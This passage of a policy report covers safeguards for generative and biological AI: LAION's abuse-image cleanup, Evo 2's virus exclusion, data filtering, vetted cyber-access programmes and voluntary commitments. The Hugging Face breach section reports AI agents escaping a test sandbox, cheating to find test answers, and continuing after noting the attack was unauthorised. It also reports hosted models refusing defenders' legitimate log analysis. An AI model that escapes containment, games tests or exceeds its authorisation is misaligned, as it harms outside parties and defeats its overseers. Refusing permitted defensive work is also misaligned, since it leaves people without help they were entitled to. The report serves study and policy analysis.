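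A ban on possessing a generator trained for child abuse images threatens few legitimate users, because such a generator has no lawful purpose. A ban covering likeness models of adults is harder to define, because those models can also produce political cartoons and harmless portraits. Even a ban on undressing tools may not apply to a likeness model, because the add-on file only supplies a face and body, and the checkpoint generates the rest of the image. Lawmakers who wanted to include such files could require the consent of the person depicted, with an exception for satire. Civitai proposed to require consent if it ever allowed the files again.

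Other EU rules deal with fakes after someone has made or posted them. The AI Act requires providers to make synthetic media identifiable, for example with watermarks. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to act on notices of illegal content. A label does not help a woman whose neighbours share a picture they know is fake, and she can report the picture only after she finds it.

Regulation can also lead a site to close to a whole country's users. Civitai became unavailable in the UK on 25 July 2025. Wagner and Cetinic describe this as an example of outside intervention after a platform failed to control its own content. The closure affected people who made landscapes and cartoons as well as those who made fake nudes, and both groups could still get the archived likeness models on Hugging Face.

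## Leaving dangerous material out of training data

Civitai banned likeness models after people had already downloaded them millions of times. A developer can act earlier by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Removing a model's refusals exposes whatever it learned in training but cannot add facts that the data never contained, so this safeguard should still work after someone uncensors the model. LAION, a German non-profit that publishes datasets for AI research, has tried this approach, as have scientists who build AI models of proteins and genomes.

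### How abuse images got into LAION-5B

LAION released the dataset LAION-5B in 2022. It lists the web addresses of more than 5.8 billion images, with the text that appeared alongside each one. People who train image generators must download the images separately. The developers of Stable Diffusion used parts of the list.

LAION filtered its datasets before releasing them, but its lead engineer knew the filters could miss illegal images. He wrote in a public chat in 2021 that there was "no guarantee all of them are out", according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* (2023). In August 2022, someone warned Hugging Face, which hosted a copy of LAION-5B, about an entry whose caption seemed to describe child abuse. One of the dataset's engineers replied seven months later that the link was dead and they had removed the entry anyway.

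American law forbids most researchers to view child sexual abuse material (CSAM), even to confirm what it is, so David Thiel, chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, had to search the LAION dataset without looking at the pictures. Thiel (2023) combined several methods in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. He started with addresses that LAION's own software had rated unsafe and ran them through PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that reduces a picture to a fingerprint and compares it with those of known abuse images. Unlike ordinary hashes, these fingerprints also match similar pictures. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff can lawfully view the material, then checked the matches.

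Thiel found 3,226 suspected abuse images, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them, or about one for every 5.8 million entries. He called this a significant undercount, partly because the lists of known images are incomplete and many pictures had already gone offline. Some images also appeared repeatedly, which could make a model more likely to reproduce particular victims' features.

Fortune (2023) quoted Thiel's impression that AI enthusiasts with little experience of such safeguards had built the dataset. It also noted that he had scanned only LAION's data, so other public datasets might contain similar images. Outside researchers cannot inspect training data that companies keep secret.

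### The withdrawal and the cleaned version

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the report. LAION (2023) said that European data-protection law required the material to be deleted immediately, a point it had discussed with Hamburg's data-protection commissioner. It also urged everyone who had a copy of the dataset to delete it or remove the suspect links.

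LAION (2024) complained that it had learned of the findings from a journalist one day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. Researchers who find a security flaw usually warn the organisation responsible first, and LAION could have withdrawn the links sooner if it had been warned earlier. Thiel told 404 Media that he had not contacted LAION beforehand and did not mean the study as a "gotcha". But the seven-month wait over the earlier report suggests that a private warning might not have been enough.

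The cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, appeared on 30 August 2024. Child-protection organisations in Britain and Canada gave LAION 16.2 million hashes of known abuse images and their addresses, and Thiel supplied more. LAION compared these with the hashes it already had of the dataset's images, so its staff never opened a suspect link. They removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Stanford had reported, and thought most of the others were probably dead.

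Publishing a cleaned list creates a new danger, because someone with the old list could compare the two to find what was removed. LAION removed about 65 million entries in all, so anyone comparing the lists would find roughly 29,000 other entries for each link that matched a hash.

Researchers can choose between this version and a stricter one that omits about 176 million entries to remove most of the sexual images. Both require users to state their affiliation and accept conditions. Hugging Face recorded 4,269 downloads of the English part of the stricter version in one month. The withdrawal therefore left researchers without a standard public dataset for about eight months, but it did not end their work with the dataset.

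LAION's upper bound of 2,236 links to abuse images covers only images that child-protection organisations had already catalogued. Matching against their lists cannot detect images that are not yet on them, and LAION concluded that automatic filters alone are not reliable enough to catch the rest.

### What stayed in the trained models

Deleting a link does not change a model that has already been trained on the picture. Thiel was cautious about how much difference the abuse images made, because an image generator can produce such material by combining what it learned from adult pornography and from ordinary pictures of children. He judged that the real abuse images probably still had some influence.

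Developers could at least stop distributing the affected models. In August 2024, ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reported that Thiel praised LAION's improvements but wanted these "tainted models" withdrawn. One was an old, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion, which Stanford had identified as the most popular model for making explicit images. It remained on Hugging Face until the company Runway removed it that week, eight months after LAION withdrew the data.

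Hugging Face's page for the cleaned dataset also lists models whose files date from October 2023 as "trained or fine-tuned" on it. The cleaned version did not exist then, so these models were almost certainly trained on the original.

Google had been more cautious with its image generator, Imagen. It trained the first research version on LAION-400M, a smaller dataset from the same organisation. Its developers audited the data, found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes, and considered it unfit for public use. A Google spokesperson told 404 Media that the company never released that version, so it had no public copies to recall.

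### A pledge among protein designers

Scientists who design proteins with AI wrote their rules before anyone had shown that their models had caused harm. Proteins carry out most of the functions of living cells. New ones could become medicines or vaccines, but the methods used to design them might also help someone design a toxin. The Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington held a meeting about these risks in October 2023. The pledge that followed, *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI* (2024), contains ten voluntary commitments. GeekWire compared the process to the Asilomar conference, where biologists drew up guidelines for genetic engineering in 1975.

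The pledge's signatories believe that the benefits of sharing scientific methods strongly outweigh the risks, and they warn against using exaggerated dangers as an excuse for secrecy. They would restrict a model only if they had identified a meaningful risk that they could not resolve. They also put much of their effort into the stage when a designed protein is made. A protein designed on a computer cannot hurt anyone before then, and making it usually means ordering synthetic DNA from a company that can check the order.

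Some of the commitments are much easier to check than others:

| Commitment | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|
| Buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders for hazards | Yes, from purchase records. Journals could also demand proof before publishing |
| Evaluate design software, and reduce meaningful risks | Partly. Developers can publish their tests, but they decide which risks are meaningful |
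| Report concerning research practices | Rarely. Nobody sees the reports that scientists decide not to make |
| Refrain from research likely to cause overall harm | Hardly. It depends on each scientist's own judgement |

At the launch in March 2024, the signatories included more than 100 senior scientists from over 20 countries, according to UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development*. A week later, Rosetta Commons' *A global commitment to the responsible development of AI tools* (2024) gave a total of 154. By April 2025 there were 186 signatories, including the Nobel laureates Frances Arnold and David Baker, and most of the 186 had evidently signed within about a week of the launch.

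The text calls for each signatory to carry out the commitments "in ways that are appropriate for them", and it sets no penalty for those who do not and creates no body to monitor them. The nearest thing to a public record of what developers do is a volunteer project, *Biosecurity Statements Repository* (Shiying. H and ptnhean, 2025), which collected between 10 and 20 examples of how the makers of biological AI tools describe and handle the risk of misuse. Practice seems weaker outside that small group. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports a warning from biosecurity researchers that developers often release new biological models without basic safety assessments.

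### Evo 2 without human viruses

Evo 2 is the clearest case of developers acting on the pledge. It works much like a language model but predicts the next letter of a DNA sequence instead of the next piece of text. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues trained it on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, as described in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. The model can estimate whether a mutation in a human gene is likely to cause disease, and it can write new sequences as long as a small bacterium's genome. The developers released its weights, code and training data.

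Before training Evo, its developers left out every virus that infects eukaryotes, which are organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as people, other animals, plants and fungi. They kept bacteriophages, which infect only bacteria. They cited the biodesign commitments, which two of the scientists who supervised the project, Patrick Hsu and Brian Hie, had signed. They also consulted experts who had raised concerns about an earlier version of Evo.

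Brixi and colleagues then checked whether the omission had worked. Evo 2 was poor at predicting the next letter in the genomes of the excluded viruses. Its scores for mutations in human virus proteins did not correlate with laboratory measurements of how well those proteins worked. When testers tried to make the model produce human virus proteins, the results were effectively random. Most developers who adopt a voluntary rule never publish such detailed evidence of its effect.

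They also warned that further training for a specific task might get around the exclusion. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) found in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* that later training could partly undo it.

The exclusion directly hinders virology, because a model that cannot predict the effects of mutations in human viruses cannot help people who study those viruses. Black and colleagues point out that it may also hold back vaccine design, which matters most during an epidemic. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses* attributes the limited use of Evo and similar models in virology to both technical and biosafety problems. The team behind the paper built LucaVirus, a separate model for viruses. Their work shows that virologists have an alternative if they can build or obtain one, and that leaving viruses out of one model does not stop other teams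 from training on them.

Research on phages could continue. In *Evo 2*, its account of the model's first year, Arc Institute, which led the project, describes the design of a small phage genome with 11 genes. Such work may eventually help doctors treat bacterial infections. The institute also counted more than 100,000 downloads of the models from Hugging Face, so the omission does not seem to have deterred many biologists.

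The developers of ESM3-open, an open-weight protein model, similarly left out sequences unique to viruses, along with others from the American government's list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. Because Evo 2's training data is public, outsiders can check what its developers omitted. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, a commentary on the governance of such models, points out that this is hard when a company or state keeps its data secret.

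### Removing hazardous biology from a language model

Virus genomes are labeled, but dangerous biology in ordinary text is scattered across millions of web pages and articles. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a developer could still filter it out. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on the same amount of text. One model used unfiltered text. For the others, software first removed documents that might teach hazardous biology.

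A program first searched each document for words on a list of relevant terms. More than 90 per cent of documents contained too few of these words to need further checking. The strictest filter removed all the rest, which made up 8.42 per cent of documents in the main phase of training and 9.36 per cent in a shorter final phase. A less strict filter worked the same way in the main phase, but in the final phase it used a second program to judge the flagged documents by their meaning, and removed 4.96 per cent. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation needed for training.

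O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models with fairly harmless exam questions on subjects close to the dangerous ones. On the original exam, always choosing the longest of the four answers gave a score of 46 per cent, compared with 25 for random guessing. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version in which the model did not see the options together. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering caused no apparent overall loss in their scores on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

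The next test was whether retraining could restore the knowledge. The filtered models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of related text. Safeguards that developers add after the main training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Retraining on ordinary encyclopaedia text did not restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid one of the best of these added safeguards.

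In absolute terms, 10,000 training steps is not many. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who has the resources to run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They expect good data to be the greater obstacle, because experts have to assemble it. The dataset they used and its exam cost more than $200,000 to make.

Filtering also doesn't prevent a model from using information that a user supplies. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models answered well when given a passage containing the answer. A second kind of safeguard helped with this, but none of the safeguards withstood retraining combined with supplied passages. Legitimate researchers can benefit from the same weakness by giving a filtered model the papers they need it to read. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that companies with closed models could let only trusted users use a library of sensitive documents, a form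 of vetted access.

The models were small, had learned from much less text than the best commercial models, and lacked the training that turns a model into a chatbot. Multiple-choice questions also do not measure what someone could do in a laboratory. The experiment does not show whether a larger model could work out some of what the filter removed.

For uncensored models, the most important limit of filtering is that it seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. When other researchers filtered toxic and generally harmful text from training data, some of their models became easier to trick into misbehaving. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request. A model can learn to write a threatening letter from ordinary novels and news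 reports, so filtering would have to remove much ordinary text to prevent it.

### Graded access to pathogen data

If the main obstacle to undoing an exclusion is getting the data, it matters who has access to it. Jaspreet Pannu, a biosecurity researcher who worked on Evo 2, told Axios that developers have no expert guidance on which data is dangerous, so some make their best guess and leave viruses out. Other people can then download the missing data and train the model on it. She wants legitimate researchers to keep their access, but objects to "posting it anonymously on the internet where no one can track who downloads it."

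Pannu and others have proposed graded access to this data. More than 100 researchers endorsed data controls at a conference for the 50th anniversary of Asilomar. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* turned the idea into five Biosecurity Data Levels, based on how much a dataset could contribute to dangerous abilities in an AI model. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Science, February 2026) recommends that governments, research funders and other organisations restrict a narrow set of pathogen data. Almost all other biological data would stay open, and governments would regularly reassess the restrictions.

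The idea also appears in broader security planning. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard report on biological threats, treats data governance as part of prevention, alongside rules for AI tools and DNA orders.

Leaving viruses out of Evo 2's training data makes the model less useful to every virologist, however trustworthy. Under graded access, an approved laboratory could train its own model on the restricted data, but the wait for approval could be serious in an epidemic. During the COVID-19 pandemic, scientists around the world relied on quickly published measurements of how mutations changed the virus, and some of those measurements might be restricted under such a scheme. The scheme would need a fast way to lift restrictions in an emergency and to approve researchers in countries without large biosecurity offices.

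It would also work better for new data than for old. Scientists have published virus genomes for decades, and a government cannot recall the copies people already have, just as LAION could not recall its list.

### Few developers and a narrow category

These rules had advantages that rules on finished models lack. Few organisations can train a large genome model from scratch. Training the larger version of Evo 2 took about 2.25 × 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, far more than a hobbyist could afford. That is still less than a quarter of the amount at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A norm for such developers needs the agreement of only a small number of teams, while one for uncensored language models would have to reach more than a thousand accounts, many of them anonymous.

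Protein designers publish under their own names and depend on one another's good opinion for grants, jobs and reviews. They can also check one another's work. Pannu and Tina Hernandez-Boussard contributed to Evo 2 and then helped Black and colleagues test how well excluding dangerous material from its training data had worked. People outside the project should run such tests too, but it is a good sign when a model's developers help to publish its weaknesses.

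The material was narrow enough to define. LAION matched images against official lists, and the Evo 2 developers sorted viruses by the organisms they infect, so both groups could say exactly what they had removed. Hardly anybody defends keeping child abuse images in a dataset, and four months after Stanford's report, the Safety by Design signatories promised to keep them out of their training data. People disagree far more about which political opinions or sexual stories a model should learn from.

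Criminal law also put pressure on LAION. It was unclear whether a list of links was illegal, but anyone who had downloaded all the pictures possessed abuse images. But the same law applied in 2022, when the warning about a single entry went unanswered for seven months. LAION acted within a day once Stanford had confirmed evidence and was about to publish it. The law made it very risky for LAION to ignore the evidence, but LAION still depended on outsiders to find it.

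No comparable law governed the decision about Evo 2, and another developer could decide differently. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, argues that voluntary safeguards are not enough and that governments need clear triggers for action before a crisis. He is himself a listed supporter of the biodesign commitments, a voluntary pledge that sets no such triggers.

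## The July 2026 breach at Hugging Face and the cost of refusals to defenders and researchers

Refusals, like gaps in training data, can hinder legitimate users, because defenders often have to send a model the same material that attackers do. Hugging Face discovered this in July 2026 while investigating a break-in on its servers.

### The break-in and the blocked investigation

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion that AI agents carried out from start to finish. AI agents are models that can run programs and take other actions on a computer. The agents reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models, datasets or Spaces.

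The security team then had to work out what the agents had done. The log held more than 17,000 events, so the team wanted language models to reconstruct the sequence, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. It first sent the material to leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".

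The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, and ran it on its own computers. The team finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days, without sending the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company. Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable local model ready before an attack, but added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

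Hugging Face did not yet know which model had powered the attack, and wrongly suggested either a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, were responsible. The company had reduced their refusals for an internal test of hacking ability. The models escaped the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers.

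OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published in August, attributes most of the break-in to the research model. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident came from those 198. OpenAI also found that training had reinforced some forms of cheating, so the reduced refusals were at most one of several causes. But some agents carried on after noting in their reasoning that attacking an outside company was probably unauthorised, and a model that still refused such work might have stopped at that point.

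### GLM-5.2 kept its refusals

Hugging Face did not use an uncensored model. Its technical report, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), also identifies GLM-5.2 as the model used in the investigation. The team ran a compressed copy made by Nvidia, according to noze's summary, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Nvidia (2026) describes this copy as an off-the-shelf version under the same MIT licence as the original. None of these accounts mentions anyone removing the model's refusals.

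The case therefore supports open weights and better access to hosted models for defenders much more than it supports removing refusals. GLM-5.2's own refusals evidently did not prevent the investigation. An uncensored derivative would have added little and might have brought side effects like the extra optimism that Fafuła measured. However, Hugging Face mostly needed a model to explain attacks that had already happened. GLM-5.2 may well refuse a security tester who asks for a new attack.

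David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said that the guardrails had "actually impaired defensive security", according to Fortune (2026). He saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. But the attack itself was a reason, since American models with reduced refusals had carried it out. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, came closer to what happened when he wrote in his newsletter The Batch that the case showed how open models make cyber defence easier. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) adds that a ban on Chinese models would have prevented Hugging Face from using one, although it accepts that such models could contain hidden backdoors.

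Open models can help attackers too. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that researchers at the company Dream found open-source AI agents behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government. It also reports Z.AI's claim that its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. Neither example shows the effect of removing a model's refusals.

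### Why a better filter would still block defenders

Over-refusal often occurs because a filter that examines only the text of a request cannot distinguish an investigator from an attacker who sends the same text. Training the filter on more examples will not solve this, because the difference is in who is asking and why.

Even a low error rate can stop a long investigation. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 1 per cent of legitimate requests, and an investigator has to make 300 of them. If the errors are independent, the chance of finishing without a block is about 5 per cent (0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.05). The error rate is probably far higher on attack logs than on ordinary text, because nearly every line of a log resembles something the filter is supposed to block.

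The 2026 evidence shows that the problem is real but not how common it is. The phrase "a large part" of Hugging Face's work is too vague to settle that. Sacks also cited 15 critical security bugs that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had fixed after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused, but SiliconANGLE (2026) points out that this figure came from one developer. Refusals may be rare on ordinary subjects, as they were in Fafuła's share-price test.

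Anthropic's own documentation is stronger evidence, because a company has little reason to exaggerate its product's faults. *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic's guide to its scheme for vetted security professionals, acknowledges that the company's safeguards may block people who are testing systems with permission or checking whether a flaw is real. Even approved users may encounter some blocks on permitted work.

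A useful test would measure the share of real tasks from security teams that each model refuses and how many harmful requests the same model answers. Both measurements are needed because a model could do perfectly on the first by answering everything, or on the second by refusing everything. Testers should count blocks by filters separately from refusals by the model itself, because only the refusals come from the model's weights.

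### Research that requires harmful output

Penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their systems, may need a model to write a working attack. Researchers in other fields also need models that rarely refuse. Some use generated hate speech to improve moderation software, and extremism researchers test how altered models respond to would-be terrorists.

Safety researchers need such models because refusals can hide what a model is able to do. If a model refuses 80 of 100 hacking tasks and solves ten of the rest, testers learn almost nothing about whether it could solve the 80 it refused. Someone who removes the refusals may then find that it can solve most of those 80. For this reason, OpenAI reduced its own models' refusals and switched off the filters it uses for the public before it ran the July test.

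Outside researchers have the same reason to test models this way, but OpenAI's experience shows what can go wrong when a highly capable model has few refusals and weak containment. The company had specialists, monitoring software and an isolated test environment, yet it did not connect the escape with the break-in at Hugging Face until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

None of this work necessarily requires a public release. A laboratory can train or alter a model for an experiment, keep the weights, and publish the results. But other scientists then cannot check the experiment unless they can make or borrow the same model. A small charity that studies extremism may not have an engineer who can make one.

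### Anthropic's three levels of access

Vetted access gives checked users a hosted model with fewer refusals. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its most capable model to a small group of organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced plans in August to expand its separate verification programme. By October that programme had three levels, which Anthropic describes as follows:

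| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work unlocked | Incident response, malware analysis, and checking and ranking security flaws | Authorised break-in tests and development of attack tools | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids, and research on the most severe techniques |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
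| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer because of high demand | None |

Hugging Face's log analysis would fall under Defense Access. But the attack lasted about four and a half days, so a company that applied after discovering a similar attack could lose much of that time waiting for approval. Defenders need to arrange access in advance, just as Hugging Face recommends for local models. Anthropic also normally requires participants to let it retain their data so that it can watch for misuse. The condition is reasonable for a programme that unlocks hacking help, but it removes the second advantage Hugging Face found in GLM-5.2, that it could analyse the logs without sending the stolen credentials to an outside company.

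An independent researcher can apply for Defense Access with a paid account, a government photo ID and, if asked, a live selfie. The other two levels are closed to individuals, including freelance penetration testers whose clients have authorised every test. A small testing firm without an established accreditation or similar proof can qualify for Red Team Access, but it must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two testers with recognised certificates. These conditions make it harder for a criminal to pose as a tester, but they also exclude beginners and people who work alone.

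Foreign researchers can qualify too, since the accepted documents include passports and national identity cards. However, according to an earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), approval also depends on an organisation's legal environment and the risk that somebody could force it to hand over its access. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve armed forces, intelligence agencies or the police, and it reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government. A researcher abroad may therefore do everything correctly and still lose access because of the country they work in.

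The programme's biggest gap is that it relaxes only the safeguards on cybersecurity, so it doesn't help biologists, moderators or extremism researchers. It also gives nobody the weights, which scientists need to study how refusals work inside a model. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, but to the same company.

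### OpenAI's vetted access programme

OpenAI began a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, individuals could verify their identity, companies could request access for a team, and people who gave further proof of their defensive work could apply for higher levels. In August, OpenAI added two tiers, Blue and Red, to the related Daybreak programme. Partners in the higher tier get a more advanced model than those in the lower one (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*). TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that a new model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, complies with most requests for authorised research on security flaws.

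OpenAI's application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, asks for extra identification and details of the applicant's professional work. OpenAI acknowledges on the form that these checks will not prevent all misuse. IT Brief New Zealand reports that individual members of Trusted Access for Cyber also had to protect their accounts with a physical security key or similar device by 1 September or return to the ordinary models. The device makes it harder for a thief to use a researcher's access, and it costs far less than a certificate or a registered company.

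Foreign institutions have had considerable success in getting access. OpenAI offered Daybreak to Ukraine's government in September, and *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month in its work with the company. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, OpenAI commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for defenders of essential services in the United States and elsewhere. Independent researchers are in a weaker position, especially in places OpenAI considers high-risk, where it has tightened its restrictions. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme only after the incident, when Hugging Face was very easy to identify as a legitimate defender.

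### Proving where a request comes from

A provider could also keep its normal safeguards and lift only the relevant one, for a single task, once it has verified the request. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* argues that Anthropic's models could analyse the logs, but that Anthropic could not check who was asking. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops technology for controlling access to data, proposes that the request carry proof of three things: who sent it, which systems produced the logs, and that an authorised team was investigating an incident.

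This would be narrower than giving an entire company a model with fewer refusals. It could also suit a small organisation that needs help once and does not want to apply for permanent access. But OpenMined is promoting its own method, and proving where a request comes from does not show that the sender has good intentions. An intruder who controls a company's servers might be able to produce convincing evidence that a request comes from that company. An independent researcher who analyses malware sent by a stranger may be unable to prove where it came from. The approach would work best for organisations that had already registered their systems and staff with the provider.

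### What a safe harbour would change

The safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024 would protect good-faith testers from lawsuits and suspensions, but it would not make the models answer. Fear of a lawsuit did not hold Hugging Face back, so a safe harbour would not have helped its investigation. It would help a researcher who wants to find and publish ways around a hosted model's refusals without losing the account needed for the work.

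The access programmes of 2026 authorise some testing that might previously have led to a suspension. But they protect only people whom a company has approved in advance, and only while it continues to approve of them. A safe harbour would protect anyone who met conditions the company had already published. The difference matters most when the findings embarrass the company. After the July incident, OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine its models' behaviour, and reports that they published their own account. This is a good example of outside scrutiny, although OpenAI still chose the reviewers.

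The US Copyright Office's position on digital locks gives American testers some reassurance, but it does not stop companies from closing their accounts, and it does not protect researchers in other countries.

A safe harbour could be the easiest arrangement for independent researchers to use, because it would not require a photo ID, a certificate or an employer. It could also help foreign researchers if the company applied its promise worldwide. But the promise would bind only that company. Prosecutors in the researcher's country could still bring charges under local law, and other companies could sue if the test spread to their systems, as OpenAI's did. A sensible safe harbour would therefore cover only tests of the company's own models and require researchers to keep those tests contained.

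### Running an open model locally

Hugging Face's method does not depend on anyone's approval. A researcher in any country who can download GLM-5.2 can run it under the MIT licence without stating an employer or a purpose, and no provider can withdraw the model in the middle of an investigation. noze recommends that security teams choose and test a backup model in advance, in case their usual one refuses.

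The main obstacle to using a local model is computing power. Hugging Face had its own powerful machines, and one reader of its disclosure asked whether organisations without an expensive server could manage with a much smaller model. Another replied that GLM-5.2 runs on four "sparks", apparently small Nvidia computers, but neither presented a test. The SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, notes that the leading commercial models are usually the best available. A defender who uses a local model to avoid refusals may therefore get worse analysis.

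Researchers who run a model themselves have to supply their own safeguards. They can draw on OpenAI's response to the July incident, which included stronger isolation, tighter limits on internet access, closer control over who can reach the weights, and more monitoring of the agents' reasoning. A small team that only wants a model to read logs can apply the same ideas easily by running the model on a disconnected computer, giving it a copy of the logs, and not letting it run any programs.

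If an unaltered model still refuses, a team can alter a copy and keep it private. Other researchers could request the copy for the same kind of study, as Kilcher arranged for the records of his bots' conversations. Independent researchers and those abroad could qualify if the team judged requests by the project and the applicant's precautions instead of by institution or nationality. Someone would still have to read the requests, and a university group may have nobody left to do so after its project ends. A public release avoids that work, but it also gives the altered model to people who would never have described their plans to the team.

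## Pledges between governments and developers and their gap for open weights

The companies that run vetted access programmes have also made promises to governments. Since 2023, two American administrations have relied mainly on such promises instead of a federal law on frontier models. The promises cover what a company does with its own models, and they have little effect once anyone can download and alter a model.

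### What 16 companies promised the White House

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined them in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force.

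Most of the commitments about particular models apply only to very advanced ones. The July version, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, covers models more powerful than GPT-4 and any other model available at the time. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, compares each new model with the signatory's own best one. Under either version, a company could publish the weights of a weaker model without testing it and still keep its commitments. Removing a model's refusals doesn't make it more powerful, so an uncensored derivative would have stayed outside the July definition even if its maker had signed.

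The promise to protect weights covers only "proprietary and unreleased" ones, so a developer that guards its weights until release day and then publishes them has kept the promise. Neither version mentions derivatives or model hubs, and Hugging Face did not sign. The closest either comes to addressing uncensored models is a promise to share information about attempts to get around safeguards.

### How well they kept their word

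Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned each of 30 phrases from the commitments into a yes-or-no test. They searched for evidence in what the 16 companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and test. They agreed on 75.6 per cent, and the whole team discussed the rest.

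The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13.3 per cent, though Apple had signed less than six months before the cut-off.

| What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark or trace AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on what models can and cannot do | 64% |
| Study risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks with companies and governments | 53% |
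| Test models for dangerous abilities, with outside help | 35% |
| Use AI to help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report faults | 34% |
| Protect unreleased weights | 17% or 23% |

The highest score is partly inflated because half the companies made no models that produce sound or images, and most of those got full marks for having nothing to label. The eight companies that did make such models still averaged 83.9 per cent. The lowest-scoring area, protecting weights, has two figures because the paper gives Palantir no points for it in one place and full marks in another. The area ranks last with either figure.

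A low score means that a company did not publish evidence, not necessarily that it broke its word. Few companies want to publish security details that could help thieves. But at least one company had published something about each security measure, so the others could probably have said more.

The scores also can't show what the commitments changed. Every company reported its models' capabilities, for example, which it would have done anyway to sell them. The first seven signatories averaged 69.0 per cent and the next eight 44.6 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better.

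None of the 30 tests concerns what happens to a model after its developer publishes the weights. Wang and colleagues recommend writing future commitments for a particular role in the supply chain, with evidence the public can check. For instance, a commitment for hubs could set a time limit for answering abuse reports and require hubs to publish how often they meet it.

### The American measures of 2026

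On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on catastrophic AI risks. A framework for the voluntary review of advanced models followed, and on 4 August White House officials went through it with staff from the main technology companies. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports, citing three unnamed people, that reviewers would examine the cybersecurity risks of the best American models, such as those from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that open-weight models would be exempt.

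*Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes the exemption more narrowly, as covering open-weight models made by American companies. It adds that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. The companies at the meeting could read it, but hubs, universities and hobbyists could not, so most people who release or alter open-weight models cannot check whether it mentions them.

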